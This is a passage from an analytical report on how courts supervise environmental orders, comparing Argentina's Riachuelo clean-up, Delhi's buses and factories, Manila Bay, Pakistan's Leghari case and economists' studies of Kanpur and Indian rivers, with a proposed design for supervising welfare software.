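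There is much less evidence about health. FARN's *‘The smell hurts’* quotes a 2013 report that a quarter of the basin's children had lead in their blood. ACUMAR told the Supreme Court in 2024 that it had finished its health maps and set up a network of clinics and laboratories. A comparable later survey of children's blood would be better evidence of whether these measures worked, but the judges did not mention one when they closed the case.

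### Why the judges stopped

The Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la Nación) ended its supervision on 22 October 2024 in *Mendoza, Beatriz Silvia c/ Estado Nacional y otros*. The judges reasoned that their role in such a case ends once the goals are clear and a body exists to pursue them. By that test, they could have stopped many years earlier, since the body, ACUMAR, has existed since 2006 and the goals since 2008.

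They also had a more practical reason. Most of the duties, such as inspecting factories and cleaning riverbanks, never end, so a court that waited for them to be completed would supervise forever. Justice Ricardo Lorenzetti, who had also signed the 2008 judgment, added that there is no day on which anyone can declare a river clean. This is a good argument against endless supervision of routine work, but it does not apply to building 17,771 homes. On the homes, the judges said only that measuring results in detail was not their job and would take too long.

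The ruling also seems inconsistent. The judges stopped supervising the clean-up, yet they refused to decide on compensation for the community because the work was still under way and nobody could yet know whether any damage was permanent.

Fainstein offers a political explanation, that more conservative judges had replaced several of those who launched the case and the environment had dropped down the court's agenda. Workload may also have mattered. Díaz Ricci (2025) reports in *Crónica 2024 de la Corte Suprema de Justicia argentina* that the court issued 12,521 rulings in 2024 with only four of its five judges.

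Unresolved disputes went to the ordinary courts, and the files that tracked compliance were archived. Marval's *"Mendoza" Case Closed* (2024) reports that the residents and the citizen groups challenged the case's closure. The groups later complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Pollution of the Riachuelo*.

### Budgets and staff after the closure

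Funding for the clean-up collapsed at about the same time, but mostly before the ruling. Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023, was cutting spending across the state. Cena Trebucq compares several budgets with the government's 2023 spending, adjusted for inflation. He wrote for FARN, a party to the case, but used the government's published accounts.

| Budget | Spent in 2024, against 2023 | Available in 2025, against 2023 |
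|---|---|---|
| Riachuelo clean-up | −76.6% | −83.2% |
| National environment department | −79.4% | −68.9% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | −66.4% | −78% |
| National parks | −34% | −40.1% |

The whole national budget for 2025 was 26.5 percent below 2023, so the clean-up lost far more than the average. But the environment department and the renewable energy programmes had cuts of a similar size, though no court had supervised them. This suggests that the cuts reflected the government's priorities rather than the closure of the case. The judges were also still supervising the clean-up for almost ten months of 2024, the year of the biggest cut. They asked ACUMAR for an update that April but do not appear to have ordered the government to restore the money.

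The closure could have contributed to the further fall in 2025, when the clean-up budget was about 28 percent below the government's spending the year before. But the renewable energy budget was about 35 percent below the previous year's spending, so even the clean-up drop may have been unrelated to the ruling. Final clean-up spending for 2025 could be lower than the table suggests, since the government had spent only 31.3 percent of the budget by the end of June.

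The staff cuts fit the closure better. Workers counted more than 100 dismissals at ACUMAR in 2024, and a group of opposition deputies was already protesting about them before the ruling (Del Plá, del Caño and colleagues, 2024). The main wave came on 1 March 2025, just over four months after the ruling. By the workers' count, about 400 people received notices. Canal Abierto's *ATE protestó contra los despidos frente a Desarrollo Social* (2025) puts the number at 350. The workers said they were losing half of the workforce. Staffing in the main parts of the national state fell by 10 to 30 percent between December 2023 and March 2026, according to CEPA's *Informe Dotación de personal público* (2026).

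ACUMAR therefore seems to have lost an unusually large share of its staff, most of them after the Supreme Court stopped asking for reports. This suggests a link but doesn't prove one. The same round of dismissals hit other parts of the government and eliminated more than 2,000 jobs by a union's estimate, as El Cronista's *Empleo público en retroceso* reports. Deputies also complained in a motion (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) that a minister had declared ACUMAR overstaffed after a 20-day audit.

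The clearest effect of the closure was that ACUMAR no longer has to report to the court on its indicators and building works, which is why FARN had to request the figures. People can still sue over new failures, but they have to start a new case each time. Several groups have asked a court to stop the sale of 90 percent of AySA, the state company that runs the new sewers, according to Noticias Ambientales' *The privatization of AySA and the defunding of ACUMAR*.

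### Delhi's buses

India's Supreme Court set a much simpler target in July 1998, when it ordered that every city bus in Delhi run on compressed natural gas by 31 March 2001. The plan came from an expert authority that the central government had set up in January 1998 under Bhure Lal, a senior civil servant. The authority stayed in place to monitor the result and report to the judges.

The operators and the government missed the deadline. Gas was scarce, drivers queued for hours to fill up, and the central government appointed a rival committee, which argued that the state should limit emissions and leave the choice of fuel to operators. The judges extended the deadline several times but kept the target. In April 2002 they imposed a fine of 500 rupees a day on every diesel bus still running, rising to 1,000 rupees after 30 days, and told the Delhi government to take 800 of the buses off the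 road each month. The last diesel city bus stopped running that December, 20 months late.

That penalty was much easier to apply than the Riachuelo fines. An inspector could see which fuel a bus used, and the operator who owed the fine could end it by replacing or converting the bus. ACUMAR's president, by contrast, could not build a house without land from the city and money from the national treasury.

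The bus order achieved its target but did not give Delhi clean air. In 2024 the city averaged roughly 100 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, about two and a half times India's annual limit. Traffic had grown, and buses were never the only source of pollution. In late 2025, some four decades into the case, the Supreme Court was still hearing petitions about the smog, and Chief Justice Surya Kant said the court should consider the problem regularly, not just in winter.

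### Manila Bay and the Leghari commission

In December 2008 the Supreme Court of the Philippines ordered 13 national agencies to make Manila Bay fit for swimming. It told the environment department to lead the work, the public works department to remove illegal structures from riverbanks, and the education department to teach children about pollution. The agencies sent progress reports to a committee led by one of the court's justices. In 2011 the court added detailed deadlines for each agency. Justice Antonio Carpio objected that the court was taking over the executive's work.

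An order to so many agencies makes it easy for each to blame another. Sewers were the main technical problem, but two private companies built most of them, and neither was a defendant. The court fined those companies only in 2019, in a separate case, for building sewers too slowly. The fines were initially set at more than 900 million pesos each.

In January 2019 the environment secretary said that faecal bacteria in the bay had reached 330 million per 100 millilitres, when the limit for swimming is 100. The figure probably came from a spot near a polluted outlet and exaggerates the state of the whole bay, but swimming was clearly still unsafe after ten years of supervision. President Rodrigo Duterte ordered the biggest clean-up campaign, which began the same year. His administration relied on the court's order, which suggests that an old ruling can become useful when a politician decides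 to act. The judges do not appear to have declared the order fulfilled.

Pakistan's best-known example was much shorter. Asghar Leghari, a farmer, complained to the Lahore High Court in 2015 that the government was ignoring its own climate policy. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah agreed that this violated Leghari's rights to life and dignity. He told ministries and provincial departments each to name a responsible official, and appointed a 21-member commission under the environmental lawyer Parvez Hassan. The commission worked from the government's existing list of more than 200 priority measures, so the judge did not have to invent a policy.

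Early in 2017 the commission reported that departments had completed about 66 percent of the priority measures. That was fast, but many of the measures were studies, plans and training, which take less time than building sewers. The percentage also counts a workshop the same as a flood defence. The commission relied on information from the departments, which it had invited to cooperate, so nobody independent had confirmed the figure.

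Shah dissolved the commission in January 2018 and replaced it with a small standing committee that could advise the government and return to the court if necessary. This was a more careful ending than Argentina's because someone kept the right to reopen the matter. Parliament had passed a climate statute in 2017 that provided for a new authority, but the government was so slow to set it up that Pakistan's Supreme Court was still pressing for it in 2024. Shah, by then a judge on that court, helped hear the case.

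### What went with compliance

| | Riachuelo | Delhi buses | Manila Bay | Leghari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | A new basin authority and three governments | Bus operators, the city and the central government | 13 national agencies | Federal and provincial departments |
| Who monitored | Lower-court judges, the national auditor and citizen groups | An expert authority | A committee under a Supreme Court justice | A commission of 21 members |
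| Sanctions | Daily fines on one official, apparently rare | Daily fines on each diesel bus | Apparently none on the agencies | None |
| Result | Major sewers built; 42% of homes | All diesel city buses gone | Bay still unsafe for swimming in 2019 | About 66% of priority measures reported complete |
| How supervision ended | Court closed the case with work unfinished | Operators met the target; the wider case went on | No formal end | Court left a standing committee |

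A countable target helps but is not enough. Argentina's housing programme had one, and the governments still delivered fewer than half of the homes in 14 years. In Delhi, the people who had to comply could also use equipment that manufacturers already sold. The Riachuelo sewers had a loan, contractors and a defined design. The homes, however, needed land, money and agreement from several governments at once.

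There is less evidence on sanctions. Delhi was the only case in which judges tied an automatic, growing penalty to each violation, and the only one in which the target was fully met. But replacing buses is easier than cleaning a river, and that may explain Delhi's success better than the penalty does. Leghari's case suggests that officials will take modest steps without any threat, especially if they chose the measures themselves.

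Monitors did best when they had a narrow job and people to do it. Bhure Lal's authority had to monitor only one fuel in one city. Argentina's monitoring body depended on an ombudsman, and Congress left that post empty from 2009. A court designing such a body should name a substitute for the official from the start. Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and lawyers remember these four partly because they were unusual.

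### Supervising an algorithm that keeps changing

A bus that runs on gas in December will still run on gas in March, but a welfare department can retrain its software, change a setting or buy another product within a few weeks, which makes the last report out of date. Suppose Telangana updates its ration card software every three months and a judge holds hearings every six. Each hearing would cover at least two versions, and evidence that took three months to prepare might describe only an outdated one.

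The order should therefore cover a task, such as "any automated means of granting, refusing or cancelling a ration card", rather than a particular program. Kenya's government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, and Colombia's turned CoronApp into another app, so an order that names one program could soon be out of date. The department should also have to tell the court about each significant change before making it, even between hearings.

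For each hearing, the department would have to report:

- every version it used since the last hearing, with the dates and what changed in the program, the match threshold and the databases;
- how many cards each version led officials to grant, refuse or cancel, broken down by district and by groups such as religion or caste where the data allow it;
- the share of cancellations that were wrong and the share of entitled families who lost cards, based on visits to a random sample by people the department did not choose;
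- how many families appealed, how long they waited and how many won;
- how many wrongly excluded families had received their cards and the missed rations;
- any change planned before the next hearing, with the results of tests on it.

The report should include refusals because a department under pressure over cancellations might become stricter with new applicants. The definition of an error should stay the same from one version to the next. If the department finds a better definition and wants to switch, it can report both for a year. Progress is hard to judge when the measures change, as ACUMAR's indicators did.

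The sample also has to be large enough to compare versions. Suppose 5 percent of cancellations were wrong under the old version and 10 percent under the new one. A gap of that size could just about be chance with visits to 200 families for each version, but almost certainly not with 600. Visiting 200 families a month would give the judge 600 for a version that lasts three months and spread the work evenly over the year.

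The department can run a cheaper test before it puts a new version into use. It can run both versions on the same records and look only at the families they treat differently. If the old version would cancel 2,000 cards and the new one 2,300, with 1,800 on both lists, the update would spare 200 families and cancel the cards of 500 others. Field workers could visit a sample of those 500 before anyone lost food. This test would not reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the monthly visits would still be necessary.

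Sanctions should apply without a new legal argument each time, as in Delhi. The judge could set a maximum error rate in advance, and if a version of the software exceeded it, officials would have to stop using the software to decide which cards to cancel until a corrected version passed. Families would keep their rations in the meantime. This pause would be a stronger incentive than India's maximum contempt fine of 2,000 rupees, because the department would lose the savings it bought the software to make. The same pause should apply if a report is late, because otherwise the department could avoid a bad result by not measuring the error rate.

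The judge should also say at the start how the supervision will end. It could reasonably end once the error rate has stayed below the maximum for four quarters in a row, through at least two changes of version, and the wrongly excluded families have been repaid. After that, an auditor could keep publishing the figures once a year, and the claimants could return to court if the rate rose above the maximum again.

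## What the measurements show about court orders and pollution

Delhi's last diesel city buses stopped running after a court order, and Argentina's governments built sewers under court supervision. These results show that people acted, but not how much the courts reduced air or water pollution, because factories also close for other reasons and cities build sewers without being sued. To isolate the effect of an order, researchers need measurements from before and after it, and from similar places without one. Economists using such data for Indian rivers and cities found a large and lasting improvement around one city, but a small and temporary one in the average case.

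### Kanpur's tanneries

In 1984 a smoker threw a match into the Ganges at Haridwar, and the river burned for more than 30 hours because a drug company had left a layer of chemicals on it. M. C. Mehta, the lawyer who also brought the Delhi air case, petitioned the Supreme Court about the whole 2,500-kilometre river. When the judges asked him to narrow his claim, he chose Kanpur, partly because its tanneries turned the water noticeably reddish.

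In October 1987 the court gave the tanneries six months to clean their wastewater or shut down. In January 1988 it told the city authorities to clean and enlarge the sewers, build latrines and deal with the waste from 80,000 dairy cattle. *Can environmental policy reduce infant mortality?* (Do, Joshi and Stolper, 2018) reports that about 20 of the 87 tanneries in Mehta's petition closed and at least 60 built plants for the first stage of treatment.

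The estimate of the effect comes from difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in the places an order affected and subtracts the change over the same years in places it did not affect. This removes the effect of anything that improved everywhere, such as vaccination. The method gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the order.

The economists compared the affected group, Kanpur and three nearby districts, with the rest of the Ganges basin. They measured deaths using a survey from 2002 to 2005 in which mothers listed all their children, covering about 648,000 births in the basin since 1971. They measured pollution using government readings of biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the oxygen that microbes need to break down the organic waste in water. India's BOD limit for bathing water is 3 milligrams per litre.

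Before the ruling, every monthly average around Kanpur exceeded that limit, and about 12 percent of babies in the area died in their first month. Afterwards, the share of months over the limit fell by 53 percentage points more than elsewhere. The death rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, or about a fifth, relative to the comparison group, and neither improvement faded.

| Period after the 1987 order | Fall in months over the bathing limit | Fall in deaths in the first month |
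|---|---|---|
| To 1994 | 49 points | 2.0 points |
| 1995 to 1999 | 55 points | 3.5 points |
| 2000 to 2004 | 58 points | 2.4 points |

The pattern suggests that the improvement came from the tanneries. Calcium, sulphates and chlorides, which tanning releases, all fell, but faecal bacteria did not. So the order to the tanneries seems to have worked, while the order on city sewage seems not to have. Newborn deaths also fell in the next districts downstream, but not farther down the river, where the pollution would have been more diluted.

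Do and colleagues also tested whether cleaner water explained the fall in deaths. A simple comparison of dirty and clean districts showed no link between pollution and newborn deaths, perhaps because dirty districts tend to have more hospitals. So they used an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was pollution upstream, usually 75 to 200 kilometres away. This pollution flows down to the next district, but its sources should have little to do with that district's hospitals.

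By this method, river pollution above the bathing limit raised a newborn's risk of death by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is too large to take literally. About 41 percent of the monthly readings in this part of the study were over the limit, and about 5.8 percent of newborns died. If the effect were 11 points everywhere, river pollution would account for more than three-quarters of all newborn deaths. The test is decent evidence that river pollution kills newborns, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the number of deaths.

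### How firm the Kanpur result is

The pollution estimate has a baseline of only 22 monthly district averages from around Kanpur, because the readings begin in 1986, shortly before the ruling. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used. When the economists used the logarithm of BOD instead of the bathing limit, they found a fall of only about 21 percent over the whole period, which they could barely distinguish from chance. The typical reading before the ruling was about 5 milligrams per litre, so many months could drop below the limit of 3 without the river becoming dramatically cleaner.

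The estimate for deaths has a different weakness, which is that Kanpur started with a higher death rate. Before the ruling, 12 percent of newborns died around Kanpur and 9 percent elsewhere in the basin. If newborn deaths had then fallen by a third everywhere, to 8 and 6 percent, for reasons unrelated to the court, difference-in-differences would still attribute a drop of one percentage point to the order. Death rates in the two areas had moved roughly in parallel before 1987, which makes this less worrying but does not rule it out. With only four affected districts, a local change such as a new hospital could also look like an effect of the order.

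The judges were not the only ones acting. Officials installed hand pumps and latrines near the tanneries in 1987 and 1988, which could have saved babies without cleaning the river. World Bank's *When does pollution policy work?*, a summary by two of the economists, adds that government incentives over the next six years led many more tanneries to install treatment. (It also puts the fall in newborn deaths at 50 percent, far more than the published paper does.)

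But several researchers who studied Kanpur on the ground, including the anthropologist Kelly Alley, concluded that the clean-up projects had failed because nobody maintained the equipment or used it properly. Shareen Joshi, one of the three economists, later examined the tanneries' shared treatment plant with George Shambaugh. They found that it worked for about two years before pollution returned to its earlier level.

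That is hard to reconcile with an improvement lasting until 2004. Closing tanneries may have produced most of the improvement, since a closed factory needs no maintenance. Pollution may also have partly returned without exceeding the bathing limit, as it would if a river went from 2 milligrams back to 2.9. Neither explanation is proven, so the first few years of improvement are more certain than the later ones.

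### How often judges favour the environment

Kanpur is one of the most famous environmental cases in India, so it may not be typical. *What AI reveals about the state of environmental justice in India*, from the International Growth Centre, an economics research organisation, covers a much broader set of cases. Its researchers found 2,996 rulings that cited India's main statutes on water, air and environmental protection, then added rulings that cited 23 related statutes, for a total of 12,615.

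Law students read and labelled 1,905 of them. The researchers also had two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, do the same work.

| Who classified the rulings | Share favouring environmental protection |
|---|---|
| People | 25.2% |
| GPT-4, with its first instructions | 48.6% |
| GPT-4, with the instructions people had | 35% |
| Claude | About 43% |

The headline finding that about a third of rulings favour protection matches GPT-4's second attempt. By the human count it is a quarter.

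The human coders and the models disagreed partly because they judged different things. In one case, a court had forbidden the use of an illegal, polluting machine. GPT-4 classified the ruling as good for the environment. The human coders expected the owner to keep using the machine, so they classified the ruling as having no effect. They may well have been right, but their count mixes what judges decided with what the coders thought would happen next. A study of whether court orders work should record the two separately, because otherwise its data will already include the coders' expectations about whether the orders work.

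GPT-4's ratings matched the human coders' about 75 percent of the time, which IGC calls robust. But the coders rated only a quarter of the rulings as favourable, so on a simple yes-or-no comparison, labelling every ruling unfavourable would also have matched their ratings about 75 percent of the time. The exact share of favourable rulings is therefore uncertain, though it was below half in both the human and the model ratings. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

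Judges can take the environment seriously and still produce a low share, because companies bring some of these cases to challenge a permit refusal or a fine, and some petitions against companies deserve to fail. A count also gives the Kanpur order the same weight as a ruling about one small workshop.

### What the average favourable ruling achieved

*Environmental Litigation as Scrutiny* (Bhupatiraju, Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) provides the only nationwide estimate of how such rulings affected rivers. The team collected 978 orders from the Supreme Court, the high courts and the National Green Tribunal, a specialised environmental court. Law students scored each order from −2 to 2 for its likely effect on the environment, and the team called an order "green" if its median score was positive. The team could match 516 of the orders to pollution readings, which covered 153 districts between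 1984 and 2020.

Comparing districts with and without green orders would be misleading, because judges may be more willing to rule against polluters where the public already demands cleaner water, and that demand could clean the river by itself. The team again needed an instrumental variable, and they used the way judges write.

The team used software to turn each judge's rulings on unrelated matters into 25 numbers that describe the judge's style. They found that judges with certain styles were more likely to issue green orders, and they assumed that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. How a judge writes about tax, for example, should not affect a river. So if districts that happened to get such judges had cleaner rivers, the likely reason is what those judges did in the pollution cases.

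A district's highest BOD reading was about 21 percent lower in a year when all of its orders were green than in a year when none were, with a margin of error from about 4 to 36 percent. The average reading did not clearly change, so the orders seem to have prevented the worst episodes rather than made the river cleaner all year.

The timing is the most interesting result:

- Before anyone filed a case, districts that would later get green orders were no cleaner or dirtier than those that would not.
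- Between filing and decision, which took eight years on average, BOD and a related measure of industrial waste were both lower.
- After the decision, pollution returned to its earlier level. In some of the estimates it was higher than that by the fifth year.

Bhupatiraju and colleagues found no improvement in infant survival at any stage. Most versions of the analysis showed no change, but one, which adjusted for air pollution, showed slightly more deaths between the first month and the first birthday. They suggest that families may have lost income when factories cut back, which is possible, but they have no direct evidence of it.

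The pollution estimate also calls for caution. Writing style is a fairly weak predictor of green orders, although the result holds up in a test designed for weak predictors. The estimate also assumes that cases are assigned to judges at random, which can be disputed. India's chief justices control which judges hear which cases, and in January 2018 four senior Supreme Court judges publicly accused the chief justice of steering important cases to chosen colleagues. But such steering would matter less for routine pollution cases, and pollution before filing was mostly unrelated to the kind of judge a case later got.

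The team also looked separately at constitutional cases, the closest match to the AI petitions in India, and found no effect. But there were only 67 such orders, and the margin of error includes the national average. The paper is a working draft from March 2024, and there seems to be no later version. IGC's related project on rulings, air quality and infant deaths, *Just air?*, does not appear to have published results yet.

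### The Supreme Court's orders on city air

Two orders from one court on the same problem can have very different results. In *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India*, Greenstone and Hanna (2014) compared cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not, using pollution readings from 1986 to 2007 for about 140 cities for air and 424 for water. They used a form of difference-in-differences that also accounted for pollution already rising faster in some cities before the policy began.

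They studied two policies that the Supreme Court had ordered and one that the central government had started itself.

| Policy | Who started it | Estimated effect after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-air action plans in 17 cities, from 1996 | Supreme Court | Nitrogen dioxide down by 9.8 micrograms per cubic metre, on the border of chance; no clear change in particulates or sulphur dioxide |
| Catalytic converters on new petrol cars in 49 cities, from 1995 | Supreme Court | Particulates down 19% and sulphur dioxide down 69%; no clear change in nitrogen dioxide |
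| National River Conservation Plan, from 1985 | Central government | No improvement in any of three measures of water quality |

The percentages give the estimated fall as a share of average levels in the late 1980s. Because pollution had been rising in the cities that adopted converters, much of the estimated fall is an increase they avoided rather than a drop from earlier levels.

The action plans were the broader of the two court policies. A plan could include new bypass roads, cleaner fuel, gas-powered buses and limits on factories, and many agencies had to carry it out. The other policy required only a catalytic converter on each new car, and officials could refuse to register a car without one. This difference makes it plausible that converters worked better, but the comparison is not quite fair to the plans, because Greenstone and Hanna had only about three years of readings after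 the plans began and the five-year figure is extrapolated from that short trend.

In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and Hanna (2011) expected converters to affect nitrogen dioxide most, but it was the only pollutant with no clear change. Converters also do little to remove sulphur dioxide, and petrol cars emit little of it, so cleaner fuel or departing factories may explain part of the 69 percent fall in sulphur dioxide. In a further check, sulphur dioxide stopped rising about a year before converters became compulsory, which also weakens the case that converters caused the fall. The check supports the particulate result better, because the trend changed two years after the policy began.

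Infant deaths fell slightly in cities with converters, by about 0.6 per 1,000 births, but chance could easily explain this. The data were poor because the official registers showed only about a third of the infant death rate that surveys found.

Greenstone and Hanna suspect that air policies worked better than river policies because the public wanted clean air more than clean water. The *Times of India* mentioned air pollution about three times as often as water pollution, and middle-class families can buy bottled water but have no similar substitute for clean air. The Supreme Court responded to that demand and followed up on its orders. The river plan had no single agency in charge and no dedicated money, and by 2009 only 82 of its 165 towns had begun building sewage plants.

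But public demand cannot be the whole explanation. Do and colleagues found no local movement for a cleaner river in Kanpur in the 1980s, and many people there worried about tannery jobs. The Supreme Court's backing was not enough by itself either, because Greenstone and Hanna found little measurable effect from its action plans.

### Why Kanpur did better than the average case

Part of the apparent contradiction between the Kanpur study and the nationwide study comes from how they measured pollution. Bhupatiraju and colleagues also checked whether a district's average BOD exceeded 3 milligrams, which is close to the Kanpur measure. On average, green orders reduced the chance of that by 14 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the 53 to 61 points in the main Kanpur estimates.

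The two studies also made different comparisons. Do and colleagues compared Kanpur with districts that mostly had no such case. The nationwide study compared green orders with other orders, so its comparison group included districts where a polluter went to court and won. If being sued makes polluters more careful even when they win, the nationwide estimate leaves out that benefit.

This makes the missing health benefit less surprising. A quarter of Kanpur's 2.4-point fall in newborn deaths would be 0.6 points. The nationwide estimate has a margin of error of about 1.2 points in either direction, so it could not reliably have detected a gain that small. It does rule out an average gain as large as Kanpur's.

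The rest of the gap is probably real. The Kanpur judges dealt with one industry, mostly in one neighbourhood, and told each tannery to install treatment or close, so anyone could check whether it had complied. The pollution board could also show that no other local source could have produced those pollutants. Few of the 978 orders probably had all these advantages. Mehta chose Kanpur because its pollution was easy to see, and researchers studied the case because it was famous, so it is closer to the best a court can do than to the usual result.

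The Supreme Court also ruled against the tanneries of Tamil Nadu, in the *Vellore* case of 1996, but evidently with worse results than in Kanpur. Ravichandran (2025) points out in *The Right to a Clean Environment* that the court was still dealing with the tanneries' untreated waste in the Palar river in 2025, more than 30 years after the original petition.

### The scrutiny hypothesis

Bhupatiraju and colleagues explain the timing of their results by proposing that polluters respond more to the scrutiny of being in court than to the judgment. While a case is pending, lawyers collect evidence, officials visit the site and reporters may write about it. A factory owner who wants to impress the judge has a reason to run the treatment plant or cut production. That reason disappears once the judge has ruled and the scrutiny ends.

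The team looked for support in company accounts. After a case began, firms that eventually lost had lower income and spending than firms that won, and the difference disappeared after the decision. This would fit owners cutting production while people were watching. But the team had usable accounts for only 48 firms around the filing date and 67 around the decision, and found no clear effect over the litigation period as a whole.

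The paper's title rather obscures another problem with the hypothesis that scrutiny alone cleans up rivers. All the main comparisons are between green orders and other orders, so every polluter in them had been to court. If scrutiny alone were enough, the polluters who went on to win should have cleaned up as well, and the comparisons would show no difference. The data support a narrower claim, that pollution fell while a case was pending if it ended in a green order, perhaps because firms pollute less when they expect to lose.

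Interim orders could explain the same pattern. The 978 orders include temporary ones, and a single case can produce several. If a judge told a factory to stop discharging in 2005 and gave the final judgment in 2010, a cleaner river in 2007 might reflect the first order rather than fear of the second. Poor maintenance could also explain the rebound. Courts often made groups of small factories build shared treatment plants, and the team notes that pollution typically fell when a plant opened and rose again when nobody paid to maintain it.

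Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at cases with no interim order, or at suits that claimants withdrew before any ruling. If pollution fell in those cases and then rose again, scrutiny would be the likely reason. If it fell only after interim orders, judges' instructions would matter more than their attention.

If scrutiny is what reduces pollution, a judge should keep the case open and send people to check, as with a continuing mandamus, and should not expect much from a strongly worded final judgment. Kanpur may be an example, since litigation over its clean-up continued in the Supreme Court for decades. If interim orders are what reduce pollution, the judge should focus more on making the first one early and precise.

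### The data an AI study would need

For a system like Telangana's ration card software, the closest equivalent of BOD is the wrongful exclusion rate, the share of entitled families who have no card because officials cancelled or refused it. A study would need that rate for several years before anyone sued, throughout the case and for several years afterwards, as well as in similar states where nobody sued. These invented figures show what scrutiny without lasting reform might look like:

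| Wrongful exclusion rate | Before the case | While it was pending | Three years after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| State whose software was in court | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Similar states | 5% | 4% | 4% |

While the case was pending, the rate fell by three points in the state and by one elsewhere, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the lawsuit's effect would be a two-point drop. Three years after the case ended, the state's rate was back where it started while the other states' rates had improved, so a researcher who stopped measuring on the day of the judgment would have called the case a success.

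The effect of court scrutiny may fade even faster with software than with factories, because a welfare department can loosen its match threshold during a lawsuit and tighten it again in an afternoon. It could also be lenient only in the claimants' district. The measurements therefore have to cover the whole state, come from someone outside the department, and continue after the case closes.

Telangana has far less data. Its 2022 field checks produced a figure for only one point during the case, and there seem to be no comparable figures from before the lawsuit or after the checks.

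In the United States, state agencies regularly review random samples of the food aid applications they refused and the benefits they stopped, to check whether each decision was correct. The reviews also count procedural mistakes, such as an unclear notice, so they overstate how many eligible families were denied or lost food aid. But they continue whether or not anyone is suing, so researchers could use them to compare error rates before and after a lawsuit. Michigan's unemployment agency measured its errors only after the harm was done. It reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that its software had made between 2013 and 2015 and found that 93 percent were wrong. That figure can't show whether the lawsuits over the system changed how the agency behaved. Other agencies may have error rates that they have never published.

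Researchers can sometimes use data that others collected for another purpose, as Do and colleagues did with the mothers' survey. India's household consumption survey records what families own and how much of their grain comes from ration shops. A researcher could use it to estimate how many poor families without a car get no subsidised grain in Telangana and in neighbouring states. But the government withheld the results of the 2017–18 survey, so there are no published figures between 2011–12 and 2022–23. Telangana introduced the software, cancelled the cards and lost in the Supreme Court between those two surveys.

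Some systems are harder to measure than ration software. Officials can visit a family and see whether it owns a car, but nobody learns whether an applicant rejected by a credit model would have repaid the loan. Police could record how often a facial recognition alert led them to stop the wrong person, but only if officers admitted their mistakes.

Researchers would also need court records showing when each case began, when the judge made interim orders and when the file closed. Even these records are incomplete in India. In April 2026 V. Venkatesan complained in the Supreme Court Observer, a legal news site, that the government had never recorded how long public interest cases take, and gave Mehta's 39-year wait as an example.

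A judge could create the missing baseline at little expense at the first hearing, before the department has had time to change anything. The judge could order the department to preserve its current software, settings and records, and could appoint someone to visit a random sample of the families it has already removed from its rolls. The claimants would get evidence for their own case, and anyone who repeated the visits later could tell whether the lawsuit had made a difference.

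## Who is heard and who bears the cost

Indian judges created public interest litigation for people too poor to sue. Critics argue that it now often serves the better off and harms people who were never in court. Much of their evidence comes from Delhi, where one pollution lawsuit put at least 35,000 factory workers out of work before the judges had heard from them.

### Delhi's factories

M. C. Mehta filed the petition over dust from stone crushers in 1985, around the same time as his cases about the Ganges and Delhi's air. In *The Case that Felled a City*, the legal scholar Anuj Bhuwania describes how the Supreme Court later used the petition to deal with a river, a forest, mining, factories and eventually shops.

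| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1996 | The court gives 168 large factories five months to leave Delhi |
| By October 1996 | It orders another 513 factories and 243 brick kilns, among others, to close or move |
| From 1996 | A survey finds that 97,411 of Delhi's 126,218 industrial units are in areas where the city plan does not allow them |
| July 2000 | Some 52,000 units have applied for new plots, and none has moved |
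| September 2000 | The court orders all polluting units in residential areas to shut |
| November 2000 | Officials close almost 100,000 units within a week; police shoot three workers dead during the protests |

The first order alone put between 35,000 and 50,000 people out of work. (Bhuwania also cites an estimate of 2.5 million workers and relatives. That looks about ten times too high if it refers to the same closures, since 50,000 families of five make 250,000 people.)

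The judges ordered owners who moved their factories to pay workers their wages during the move and a bonus of a year's salary, and owners who closed to pay six years' wages. But only permanent employees qualified, and two years later only one of the 168 factories had paid anything. When three unions asked to be heard, the judges replied that the court would protect the workers without their help, but did not put this promise on the record. When the unions' federation later complained that owners were disobeying the orders, the judges suggested that it try the labour commissioner.

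The owners could not speak for the workers, because many owners gained from the closures. Labour law had made it almost impossible to shut a large factory, but the order let owners do so and sell at least 32 percent of their land as commercial property, although the government had supplied the land cheaply for industry.

In the judges' defence, the city plan of 1990 already barred heavy and hazardous industry from Delhi, and poor families breathed the smoke too. But the plan also promised industrial plots elsewhere, and the judges enforced the ban before the government had developed those plots. Officials share the blame for what happened in November 2000, because they closed even units that did not pollute when they faced contempt proceedings. The judges scolded them for it. The officials had gone further than the court told them to, as ministers in Nepal did when they banned platforms.

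Shopkeepers fared better when the court used the same petition in February 2006 to order the closure of shops in residential areas. Officials had sealed about 15,000 shops by May, when Parliament passed a law suspending such action for a year. Both main parties needed the support of Delhi's traders. The law also protected slum dwellers and street vendors for the year, so on this occasion the politicians whom the judges accused of "appeasement" did more for the poor than the court did.

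### A lawyer with no client

In long cases, Indian judges often appoint an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", a lawyer who sorts the evidence and advises them. This can be very useful because an amicus can stay on a case longer than the judges. Supreme Court judges usually hear such a case for two or three years, while Harish Salve served as amicus in the Delhi air case for about two decades. But an amicus has no client who can correct or dismiss him. In the shops case, the judges sent every petition about a sealed shop through another amicus, Ranjit Kumar, who decided which ones they would hear and when.

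Delhi's auto-rickshaw drivers illustrate the risk. Without first hearing them, judges froze the number of permits for these three-wheeled taxis in December 1997 and later ordered the taxis, along with the city's buses, to switch to natural gas. A conversion kit cost 25,000 to 30,000 rupees, banks rarely lent to drivers, and thousands sold their vehicles and permits to financiers. The number of registered auto-rickshaws fell from 72,429 in 1997 to 55,236 in 2010. By 2011, a vehicle with a permit cost 650,000 rupees, while the vehicle alone cost 140,000.

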